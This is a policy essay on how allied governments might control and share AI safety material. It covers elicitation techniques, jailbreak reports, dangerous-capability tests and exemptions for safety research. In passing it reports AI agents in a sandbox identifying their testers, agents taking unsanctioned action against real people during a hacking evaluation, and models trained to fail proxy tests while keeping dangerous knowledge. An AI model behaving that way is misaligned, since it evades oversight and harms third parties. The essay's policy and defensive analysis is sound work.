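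Safety research is almost entirely know-how, so the Bucy report is a better guide to it than most of CoCom's list. By the report's reasoning, a British tester who spends a year inside the American institute learns far more than a colleague in London who reads the published scores. The same is probably true of interpretability, because much of the skill is knowing which experiments are worth running.

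The task force's 1976 ranking put engineering documents in the middle, since a manual for making chips was of limited use to a country without a plant and trained staff. But an elicitation technique may be a folder of prompts and software that anyone with access to the model can run the same afternoon. Because such a folder is both know-how and a finished product, an AI list should treat it as strictly as the task force treated teaching.

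The task force also advised against relying on a buyer's promise about how it would use know-how. A Soviet factory's promise to make only civilian chips was nearly impossible to check. An allied institute's promise to use a technique only for testing is more reliable, partly because the two institutes will keep working together and the ally has less reason to break it. However, the promise doesn't protect the technique from being stolen.

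### The model-weight entry of January 2025

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added AI models to the American control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives this definition. The entry also covered weights that a foreign company had produced in a data centre with controlled American chips, including versions later fine-tuned (trained a little further for a particular purpose).

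The entry is easier to administer than most definitions in this field. An officer could use the developer's training records to check whether a model was above the threshold, without knowing anything about what the model could do.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* noted that the entry did not control open weights, which the developer has made freely available to the public. The rule's security guidelines also did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" (BIS, 2025). The entry did not restrict the use of a model over the internet, and because it covered only weights, it did not control tests, interpretability tools or elicitation techniques. BIS did recognise that techniques could be valuable, since it required approved data-centre operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as the weights. But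 this was a security condition for those operators and did not put the techniques on the list.

BIS never enforced the entry. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026. Under the department's published plan, that rule would have rescinded parts of the 2025 framework, but BIS withdrew it in March. In May, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect.

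An allied official who looked up the American regulations that month would therefore have found an entry for model weights that no American officer was applying. CoCom's low-end items had also stayed listed but unapplied because the allies could not get them off the list, whereas the American government alone was responsible for the state of its own entry.

A month later the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by private letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the order could have targeted the models' weights, their dangerous outputs or any access to them. A control on weights would barely affect ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers, but would shut out foreign employees. A control on outputs would affect customers only when they received dangerous outputs. A control on all access would affect every foreign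 user, and it is far from clear that American law treats remote use of a model as an export. An entry on a published list has to state which of the three it controls before anyone can apply it.

### Why computing thresholds age

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. Suppose developers learn each year to reach the same ability with a third of the computation. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in January 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The later models would fall well below a control threshold of 10²⁶ operations but be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more ordinary commercial models cross the threshold.

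As fast computers became commonplace, CoCom's thresholds covered too many machines, and the members could fix this by raising the thresholds whenever they managed to agree. The 1991 panel suggested indexing thresholds so that they rose automatically with the general level of performance. A threshold on training computation covers some ordinary models and also misses some small, dangerous ones. If officials raise it to release the ordinary models, they also release more of the dangerous ones.

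It also misses most of what happens after the main training. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper, the human-feedback training that made GPT-3 much more useful took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. BIS let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model even outside the allied countries, as long as this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. Elicitation may need no training at all, so a list meant to cover it has to be based on the change in what a model can do.

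### Wassenaar after 2022

Wassenaar requires consensus to change its lists, so Russia can block any addition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the members could agree on few important new controls. Several governments that wanted to control quantum computers and the newest chipmaking technology added them to their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and Japan followed in 2024 with largely matching entries. In September 2024 the United States added its own entries and created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the wording.

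Some proposals to update the list still get through, including those behind the EU's additions of September 2026. But a new AI entry that only the Western members want would probably have to be adopted country by country, as the quantum entries were. The American entry on model weights was a national measure from the start.

With parallel national lists for AI safety material, Russia has no veto, and Singapore and Kenya could join without belonging to Wassenaar. But the controls are harder to remove. CoCom could remove an item for everyone in one meeting, whereas parallel controls end only when each government repeals its own, and the first to do so may look lax. Each national list should therefore include the same expiry date from the start.

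### A draft entry for elicitation techniques

The following entry is a sample. Its numbers are matters of judgement, and the institutes would have to adjust them after a trial.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Item | Prompts, software, settings, training data or written instructions that improve an AI model's performance on a task in the annex |
| Purpose | Somebody developed, adjusted or selected them for such a task |
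| Detail | A competent engineer could use them to reproduce the improvement without further help |
| Gain | They raise a generally available model's success rate on the annex's reference test by at least 10 percentage points over the best published method |
| Exclusions | Published material, test scores, and harnesses that come without the techniques |
| Grade | For a gain of 30 points or more, an individual licence. For a smaller gain, any member institute may receive the item if it reports who used it and why |
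| Expiry | For hacking techniques, 12 months after an institute first classifies the item, unless all members agree to renew. For biological and chemical techniques, no automatic expiry |

The annex would name the dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers, and the institutes would keep its reference tests private. The requirement for detail comes from the Bucy report, and the lighter grade corresponds to CoCom's List III. The gain is a rough version of the task force's distinction between small and revolutionary advances. It compares an item with the best published method, so the standard rises without a meeting whenever somebody publishes a better one. The institute that wants to share the item would run the reference test and give the licensing officer the result, and a second institute could repeat a sample of the tests to check the first one's results.

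Suppose a laboratory writes software for ordinary programming that lets a model keep notes, use a debugger and retry failed steps. The software also raises the model's success at hacking tasks from 22% to 38%. That gain is large enough to qualify for control, but the software stays off the list because nobody developed or selected it for hacking. If an institute then spends a month tuning the settings on hacking tasks, the settings file could come under control, but the institute could still share the software without it. Developers can abuse this purpose requirement by describing almost anything as general. Without the requirement, though, the entry would cover a good deal of normal software engineering. Security researchers made a similar complaint about Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software.

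The second item is a set of 400 transcripts from a hacking test, which one institute wants to send to another so they can compare how they mark answers. The entry applies, even though the sender thinks of the transcripts as results, because they contain the full prompts, which an engineer could copy to reproduce a gain of 18 points. At that level, the partner institute may have the transcripts if it reports who uses them. The sender could also remove the prompts, or send only the scores, which need no permission.

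The draft gets the third item wrong. The item is a single line advising testers to allow a model 100 attempts at each hacking task instead of 10, because its success rate keeps rising with more attempts. On the reference test, this raises the rate from 25% to 41%. The draft would require the institute to report this advice because somebody chose the number for hacking tasks and any engineer could follow it. That requirement makes no sense, since anyone with enough money would think of making more attempts.

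The gain requirement mistakenly compares a large computing budget with a small one. It should read "over the best published method with the same computing budget". With that change, the advice about 100 attempts produces no gain, and anyone can share it. A method for coordinating the 100 attempts would still count as a gain if it did better than 100 ordinary attempts.

An officer in Tokyo should be able to look up all three decisions before ruling on a fourth item. As of 1987, CoCom's members could not easily look up their own past rulings because nobody had put them on a computer, and the National Academies recommended that the members start a file.

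## Exempting safety work from the controls

Even a carefully worded entry on an export control list will cover some work that protects people. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added "intrusion software" to their dual-use list to keep spyware away from repressive governments. Security researchers soon found that the entry also covered much of what they sent one another to get software fixed. The members took four years to agree on exemptions, and the United States took another four to put the entry into force.

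### Spyware and the two-step definition

The Arab Spring had revealed that governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France then negotiated the entry and a companion entry on equipment for monitoring internet traffic. In January 2016, Kevin Wolf of the Commerce Department told a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees that the intended targets included products from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016). Soon after the entry appeared, Just Security reported that the makers of FinFisher, Gamma's product, marketed it to secret police agencies.

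The entry defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then either to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions from outside. Most exploits, short programs that take advantage of a flaw, fit this definition. The members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that they left it out because a control on malware itself would have stopped researchers from sending samples to antivirus companies.

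The distinction works well for a product like FinFisher. The seller needs a licence for the console that the police use to direct the program on a dissident's phone. Nobody needs one for the program itself, but the police have little use for it without the console.

Exemption works less well for security research, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software describes a technique that ordinary software also uses. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that changes how programs run in order to patch or monitor them. They thought Detours counted both as intrusion software and as a controlled tool for making intrusion software. They proposed instead controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since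 surveillance depends on that. Their definition fit surveillance software more closely, although they needed several pages to explain why it would not also cover web advertising and phone apps.

### A flaw report that needed several licences

BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would need a licence to export to any country except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS would by default refuse a licence for anything with a "zero-day" capability, the ability to exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

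BIS also published answers to common questions. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, quoted and criticised them in a public comment. Under those answers, the parts of a typical flaw report would have been treated as follows.

| Part of the report | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Description of the flaw and its cause | No |
| Sample exploit | No |
| Unpublished explanation of how to make the exploit work reliably against the device's protections | Yes |
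| Software specially designed to generate such exploits | Yes |

A researcher could therefore send the exploit but not explain how it worked. Companies need the explanation because they give low priority to flaws that their existing protections already block. Bratus also doubted the first row, because explaining what causes an unknown flaw gives an attacker most of what they need to exploit it.

Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware told the hearing about a real case. A researcher in Poland, working for a company with a Dutch parent, had found a flaw in VMware's software. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. Several of the American staff were foreign nationals. Mulholland counted licences from Poland to the Netherlands and the United States, from the Netherlands to the United States, from the United States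 to Canada, and several more for conversations inside the American office.

That count was slightly off. The American proposal exempted Canada, and EU members don't normally require licences for dual-use items that move between them. But VMware would also have needed a licence for India, which Mulholland left out. The corrected list still has three licences for crossing borders, plus those for the American office. The researcher might not have known which countries to apply for, because a rotating team around the world read the mailbox for reporting flaws.

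### The objections and the supporters' case

BIS received 264 comments, which Wolf described as generally negative. Martin and Willis (2015) wrote for Google that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer. The security company Symantec, which then needed fewer than a dozen licences, expected to need at least 1,000 more and to spend an average of six months preparing each application. Bratus supervised foreign graduate students and worked under confidentiality agreements with manufacturers, so ordinary conversations in the laboratory could have become deemed exports. The Department of Homeland Security also wanted the government to re-examine the proposal.

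Supporters thought much of this alarm was mistaken. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) replied that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. Some of the trouble came from American drafting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the proposal but noted that the British version of the entry did not affect the reporting of flaws, and called the American rules much broader (EFF, 2015). A State Department official told the hearing that most other members had applied the entry for over a year "without apparent controversy".

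The entry also gave governments some power over the companies it was aimed at. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general permission to export outside the EU. But as Hinck points out, there were further revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators, so the benefit was limited at best.

The supporters were right about the aim, and a sympathetic licensing office could probably have applied the entry without hurting anyone. But researchers would still have to decide, before sending an email, whether sending it was a crime. Those at large companies can ask the company's lawyers, while someone working alone is more likely to send nothing.

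### Whether the entry deterred research

Evidence that the entry actually deterred security work is thin and comes mostly from companies that opposed the entry. Symantec's representative told the hearing that other American companies were already pulling back from international research because their lawyers considered it too risky, but she did not name them. Symantec itself was delaying a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of obtaining licences in Wassenaar countries.

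More than half of the flaws reported to VMware in 2015 still came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries. Mulholland thought most of these reports would have required a licence. Most members outside the United States had already adopted the entry, so any researchers there who reported flaws were either ignoring it or living under governments that did not apply it to them. Nobody can count the reports that researchers decided not to send. The entry probably deterred cautious companies with large legal departments more than it deterred individuals, at least while no one was prosecuting individuals.

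### The exemptions of 2017 and the exception of 2021

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to companies and associations that had commented. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, she told them that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software. Mulholland and another security specialist, Katie Moussouris, joined the technical talks that June. But at the December 2016 meeting, the American delegation failed to persuade the other members to accept narrower language.

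The government had agreed to the entry without hearing from enough of the people affected, and was now trying to undo it. The head of its Wassenaar delegation told the hearing that the industry's reaction had been a surprise. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) suggests that agreeing to another entry is often politically easy because each member decides for itself how to apply the list.

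The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the control on tools to those for generating, delivering, or exercising "command and control" over intrusion software. They excluded software that only installs updates and does so with the owner's permission. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. It defines cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

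Moussouris called the result a victory "not of perfection, but of progress" in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. The Polish researcher could now explain the exploit to VMware without a licence. But the exemption covered only technology, and the broad definition of intrusion software remained. A company still needed some other permission to send a controlled testing tool to a colleague abroad.

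In October 2021, BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. It allows companies to send the controlled tools and technology to most countries without applying for a licence or filing paperwork. It does not cover countries under the strictest American restrictions, such as Iran. It also generally excludes government bodies in a longer list of countries, and private recipients in some of those, including China. Private recipients in China may still receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

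ACE counts government-run research institutions as government bodies, so an AI security institute would qualify as one. The exception would cover an institute in London or Tokyo but not one in Beijing. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, far fewer than Symantec alone had expected from the 2015 proposal. However, BIS based much of its estimate on rough shares of general export data. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay reported in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022).

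An AI alliance should write its exemption for safety work at the same time as the control entry, while those drafting the entry still need other people's agreement. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's security research bulletin, drew much the same lesson when it compared the intrusion-software dispute with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

### Why the older exemptions are not enough

Export rules already exempted published information in 2013. American export regulations do not cover published software and technology. Wassenaar also exempts basic scientific research, but its definition excludes work directed mainly at a practical objective. Most safety work would not qualify, because it has a practical objective, such as testing whether a model will help a hacker.

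The American exemption for research is broader. President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was learning too much from American universities. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security required secrecy. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

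The Commerce Department's regulations apply this policy through the fundamental-research exclusion. Technology or software that results from such research is not controlled if the researchers intend to publish it. They lose the exclusion if they accept a sponsor's ban on publication, though they may let the sponsor check a draft for its own trade secrets. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled material that someone gives them for the research. If a government controlled a model's weights, a university could publish its interpretability findings without a licence but might need one to let a foreign student work with the weights.

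These exemptions suit ordinary research papers but work poorly for material that a careful person keeps private. A researcher who publishes an attack method online needs no licence for the published material, but one who tells only the manufacturer may need one. An AI institute that withheld a dangerous test from publication would likewise lose the exemption that might have let it send the test to an ally.

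The American exemption for standards work has a similar limit. In 2019 the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. American companies were then unsure what they could say at technical standards meetings with Huawei. BIS issued a rule in 2020 to let them take part, and in 2022 extended it to cover standards work with other listed organisations. The 2022 rule allowed companies to release certain less sensitive technology and software, including some for encryption, while developing or applying a standard that the participants intended to publish.

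A similar exemption would cover the institutes' discussions of how to score a test or report its results, but not the most sensitive elicitation techniques, which are neither low-risk nor meant for publication.

### Purpose, content or recipient

The most workable criterion for an exemption is who receives the research. Both an officer and the sender can find out, before anything is sent, whether a company built the model in question or whether an institute is on an agreed list.

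Purpose is much harder to check, because nearly all safety researchers and many attackers would describe theirs as defensive. Purpose works better as a limit on an exemption, as in ACE, where an investigator can later look for evidence that the sender knew about a planned attack.

Using content as the criterion failed in 2013 because the same code can repair a system or break into it, but it is still necessary for the most dangerous material. Instructions for making a nerve agent are hazardous in anybody's hands, and even a trusted recipient can lose them.

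Choosing by recipient also has a weakness, because whoever keeps the list can leave people out. When the American government partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, it did not publish the names of the hundred or so organisations it had approved. A company left off an unpublished list would find it hard to complain, so the list has to be public.

### A draft exemption and three cases

The draft below would accompany the earlier sample entry on elicitation techniques. That entry requires an individual licence for a technique that raises a model's success at a dangerous task by 30 percentage points or more.

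1. Anyone may send an AI developer, or a body coordinating repairs, information about a flaw in the developer's model or safeguards so that the developer can fix it. The information may include prompts and working examples.
2. Member institutes may send tests, safety tools and results to one another, and to private evaluators that a member has approved, for use in testing. Each member publishes the names of those it has approved. Any reporting duty in the entry still applies.
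3. Clause 2 does not cover techniques that need an individual licence, or hazardous chemical and biological content. A sender using clause 1 must leave out a model's hazardous answers on those two subjects but may include the prompts.
4. The recipient's staff may use the material whatever their nationality, if they need it for the repair or the test.
5. None of this applies if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the material for an attack or pass it to someone who will.
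6. The sender keeps a copy, with the recipient's name and the date, for five years.

Suppose a researcher in Canada finds prompts that jailbreak a French company's model and raise its success at hacking tasks from 20% to 55%. Under the entry alone, the researcher would need an individual licence to tell the company, because the gain is 35 points. Clause 1 lets the researcher send the report the same day, and clause 4 means nobody has to check the citizenship of the people who read the company's mailbox.

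The prompts also work on models from three other companies, one of them Chinese. Clause 1 covers reporting to all three, because each company is responsible for its own model. Some governments would object to telling the Chinese company, since it could try the prompts on its competitors' models. The researcher can reduce that risk by telling the other companies first and giving them a few weeks to fix their models. ACE already lets Americans report software flaws to private companies in China, and an AI exemption should do the same, because people in allied countries may use the Chinese model too. A broker who buys and resells jailbreaks would not qualify, because a broker doesn't fix the models.

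**An unpublished dangerous-capability test.** The British institute wants to send its Japanese counterpart 200 hacking tasks with the software that marks them, and 100 biology questions with hazardous answers. An exclusion for fundamental research would not help because the British institute will not publish any of this. An exemption for repairing flaws would not help either, because the Japanese institute isn't repairing one. Clause 2 lets the British institute send the hacking tasks and marking software, provided that they don't include a technique that needs an individual licence. Clause 3 holds back the biology answers and any questions that are hazardous on their own. An exemption based on purpose would have released everything, since the institute's purpose is proper.

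The British institute still has to check other control lists. A more recent Just Security article argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that American rules on weapons and dual-use goods already control. Rozenshtein makes a related point about the dual-use rules, whose definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer key written in Washington could therefore come under an older entry on missiles or hacking tools, even if it were exempt from the AI entry. ACE would often solve the problem for hacking tools. For the rest, an institute should check each test against the older lists while writing it and mark any controlled parts, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each ally.

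A program that writes jailbreaks and refines them until one works can help developers test their models, but it can also help criminals attack them. Suppose Canada's institute wants to send such a program to a private evaluator in Singapore and a university group in Seoul. Clause 1 would let either of them report the jailbreaks that the program finds, but it doesn't cover the program itself. The 2017 exemptions similarly cover an explanation of a flaw but not the software that controls an attack.

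Under clause 2, the evaluator may receive the program if Singapore has approved it, unless the program contains a technique that needs an individual licence. The university group would have to seek approval or a licence, and small groups are the least able to do that. Mulholland expected small security companies to stop reporting flaws if they had to apply for several licences first. Members should therefore have to answer requests for approval within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal.

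Canada's institute could avoid all this by publishing the program online, if Canada exempts published software as the United States does. The university group and everyone else would then have it within minutes. If approval takes six months, some researchers will publish even tools they would have preferred to share with only a few people.

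## Sharing evaluation methods

An institute can often help an ally test a model by sending most of an evaluation and withholding only the dangerous part. It has to store the parts separately first, because a file that contains both the test code and the answers is as sensitive as the answers.

### The parts of an evaluation

Besides the harness, the questions and the elicitation method, an evaluation has a written protocol that sets out which questions to use, how to word the prompts and how to mark the results. It also has an answer key, which may be a list of correct answers, a program that checks answers, or a rubric that tells the marker what a good answer must contain. Running the test produces scores and transcripts.

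| Part | What an ally can do with it | What it gives away | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Run its own tests and keep comparable records | Almost nothing | Anyone |
| Written protocol | Repeat a test in the same way | What the evaluator looks for | Anyone, once the sender has removed prompts for dangerous tasks |
| Questions | Test models that the sender cannot reach | Which dangers worry the evaluator and, occasionally, a dangerous idea | Member institutes, if the questions are harmless in themselves |
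| Answer key | Mark answers without hiring its own specialists | On a dangerous subject, the hazardous knowledge itself | Member institutes, except for hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Elicitation method | Check whether a low score reflects the model or a careless tester | A way to get more out of the model | Institutes that the control list allows |
| Scores | Decide whether to adopt or restrict a model | Which models would serve an attacker best | Usually the public |
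| Transcripts | Find mistakes in the marking | Everything in the prompts and answers | Whoever may receive the most sensitive item inside |

The network's own guide gives an idea of how much of a protocol can be public. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to divide a test into three sets with no questions in common: two to five questions for experimenting by hand, roughly 70–80% of the test for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported score. A score on the questions used for tuning would be misleading, because the prompts would have been fitted to those questions. The guide also covers settings such as how long a model may reason. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person, where the techniques are often more sensitive.

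Evaluators who follow the guide also keep records of every prompt and answer, including any jailbreaks they tried. An institute will therefore hold the sensitive parts on its own computers even if it never shares them.

Transcripts can also reveal information about the evaluator. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, discovered which institute was running it, deduced the identity of one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. Anyone who received that transcript would have learned the same things.

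*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dataset that is too dangerous to release, perhaps with some made-up examples. Evaluators could share jailbreak methods with the model's developer and with trusted bodies such as the network's institutes, but not with the public. ISED also wants evaluators to keep private a large share of any test, even a harmless one, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

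### How a test can help someone build or misuse a model

An institute can test an elicitation technique on everyday tasks to find out how much it also improves a model in ordinary use. Suppose a set of prompts raises a model's success at hacking tasks by 18 percentage points and at routine programming by 15. The prompts are then mostly a general improvement, useful to any programmer. If routine programming improves by only one point, the prompts are a hacking aid that few people except testers and attackers could use. The general improvement would spread further, but institutes should accept that leak, just as the draft control entry leaves out general programming software, and concentrate on containing the hacking aid.

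A test of a dangerous skill can also help someone build a model with that skill. They can train several versions, run the test on each and keep the one that scores highest. This requires the test questions and a way to mark the answers, so published scores alone are not enough.

Tests that give credit for partial success are the most useful to such a builder. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets with each flaw, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, never reached the last stage but still scored 32%. If the test had counted only finished attacks, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, and its developer could not have told from the score whether the next version was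 any closer to finishing one.

Evaluators want partial credit for much the same reason, since it gives them warning before a model can finish an attack. For a new test, the institutes could exchange stage-by-stage results and restrict access to the software that awards the credit. Restricting ExploitBench would achieve nothing because anyone can already download it.

### What the institutes have tested together

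The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to exchange research and staff. By the end of that year they had tested two models before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

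In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's testing tool), was due to publish the weights. Besides ExploitBench, they used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

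CAISI cautioned that the simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. Readers did learn that a model they would soon be able to download could attack a weakly defended company, but an attacker could have found that out by trying the model, and companies needed the warning. The published account gives the size of the network and the number of steps but does not describe the steps, which seems about right for a public document.

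The wider network has run three joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, in February 2025, to study whether results changed with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third and largest, published that July, covered agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

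To test agents for fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, mostly from public datasets. Kenya wrote ten of them. The institutes then translated the tasks into eight other languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks told the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the agents' tools only simulated their effects, so an agent that agreed to send somebody's savings to a thief could not do so.

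Two models acted as agents and two others marked the results, with people checking the marks. An agent passed a task if it avoided the harm without refusing an innocent request. The better agent passed 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other agent 35%. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the highest rates were around 99%, though the models and subjects were different.

The models that did the marking disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If an allied institute cannot trust the automatic marks, it needs the transcripts to check them, and transcripts are often the most sensitive part of an evaluation.

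The institutes did not all run the same tests. France and South Korea tried different models, marking instructions and settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Australia and France added measures of their own. In the hacking work, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of challenges, Cybench and Intercode, on two open models. They began with common settings:

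| Setting | Common starting point | What happened when institutes changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | Higher values made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other |
| Attempts per task | 10 | The two models responded differently |
| Limit on text processed per attempt | 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) | Doubling it produced almost no extra successes |

Other institutes helped to read the transcripts, which showed that the models had encountered faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The scores may therefore have been too low, although a stronger model might have worked around the faults. An ally that had received only the scores would not have known about the faults.

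These exercises show that institutes can share harnesses, protocols and harmless tasks, even across nine languages. They provide much less evidence about sharing dangerous material, because most of the tasks were public and the report does not name the models. The listed participants also include every member of the ten-member network except the United States, which has some of the most sensitive material.

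### Inspect and Moonshot

Singapore ran its part of the third exercise on a test harness called Moonshot. Britain released its own harness, Inspect, in the spring of 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Both now come with many public tests installed. NAAIMES recommends this kind of software because it handles errors and records results in a standard way, so each institute doesn't have to write its own code and risk introducing bugs.

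An ally that receives a test for AI agents also needs a safe place to run it. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An institute that sends such a test should therefore include instructions for isolating it, and should probably ask to see the ally's set-up first.

### Proxy questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, by asking about related background knowledge. A model that cannot answer the background questions probably cannot help much with a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists worked out what an attacker would need to know and then wrote questions about the background to it. A question might concern a laboratory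 method that has many harmless uses but is also needed for a dangerous procedure. They removed questions that were too sensitive and checked the test against US export rules, and anyone may download it.

Li, Pan and colleagues used the benchmark to test a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from models. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the technique cut the biology score from about 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%). The score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point.

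A high score is harder to interpret, since a harmless biology student would also do well. Leading models have also become too good for many question-and-answer tests. In April 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off, and the models outscored all the human experts on the group's knowledge tests. An institute can still use proxy questions to decide that a weak model needs no further testing, but a strong model needs a more sensitive test.

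Developers can also train a model to fail the proxy questions while it keeps the dangerous knowledge. The institute that wrote the proxies should therefore keep a private set of hazardous questions and regularly check that the two sets rank models in roughly the same order. It can tell allies how closely the rankings agree without showing them the private questions.

### Hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing a test's questions with cryptographic hashes of the answers instead of the answers themselves. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. To mark a model's answer, the tester hashes it and checks whether the result matches the published string.

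An attacker can still find a hashed answer by guessing. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four guesses. If the answer is one of 50,000 technical terms, an ordinary computer can try them all in well under a second. The publisher can choose a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes one second, trying all 50,000 takes about 14 hours on one processor, or a little over eight minutes on a hundred.

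Six words chosen at random from the same list would be safe, because there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, but the words in an answer to a biology question are not random. Changing a single comma in a long answer also changes the whole hash, so a model that gave the right answer in slightly different words would get no credit.

Better models make it easier to guess the answers to test questions. A model can list the fifty most likely answers, and anyone can check them against the published hash. For a dangerous question, this is worse than a leak of test material, because an attacker who could not otherwise tell whether an answer was correct can easily find out. Institutes should therefore not publish hashes of answers to hazardous biology questions.

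Hashes suit some hacking challenges much better, because the answer is often a long random string that nobody can guess and that can be written only one way. The string is hidden on the target machine, so the owner of the test has to run that machine. Anyone who received a copy could search it for the string.

### Secure enclaves

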